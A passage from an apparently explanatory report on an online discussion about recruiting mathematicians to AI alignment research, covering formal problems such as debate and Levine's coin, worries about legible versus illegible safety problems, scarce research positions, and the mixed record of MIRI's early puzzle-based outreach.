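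The objection applies well to MIRI's agenda but less well to debate or Levine's coin, where people have found precise statements that still have some bearing on AI. According to the same reply, progress is still possible if somebody formalises the problems in a way that makes them tractable without losing their relevance.

In a more pessimistic reply, a commenter who had been out of the field for a couple of years doubted that anyone can feasibly point newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter, because those parts require people to live with large unresolved questions for years, and few seem inclined to. The commenter estimated that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would still not come close to a solution. If this view is right, a list of crisp problems could do harm by giving people something more comfortable to work on. The view is hard to test, though,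 because it holds partly that the important work can't be described to outsiders.

Others worried about where the new arrivals would end up. One argued that their grasp of strategy matters more than their technical skill, and cited a distinction from late 2025 between legible and illegible safety problems. A problem is legible if company leaders can see that it is unsolved and would delay a release because of it. Solving such a problem may bring the release forward while the illegible problems remain. Precise mathematical problems seem more likely than most to be legible. Xiaoyu He himself said that recruiting mathematicians to alignment was a "stretch goal", and that it would be much easier to persuade them not to join the frontier labs.

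Positions are also scarce. A mathematical physicist who was moving into safety work reported that Resolution's learning theory team had stopped taking applications because it had received too many.

Levine joined the discussion to announce his repository, which had gone live that day. Another commenter asked about MIRI's attempt, in about 2012 to 2014, to divide its agenda into fun puzzles for mathematicians. The commenter wanted to know whether this had ever won over someone whom the general arguments would not have persuaded, or produced obviously useful work.

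The record is mixed. FairBot and logical induction brought Critch into contact with willing mathematicians, and the mathematics in Levine's survey begins with FairBot. The three theorists who repaired the debate theorem did useful work on a problem that others had stated for them. But none of them is clearly a sceptic who was converted by a puzzle. Murfet, Tsimerman and Winer all changed field at least partly because of what they expected AI to become.
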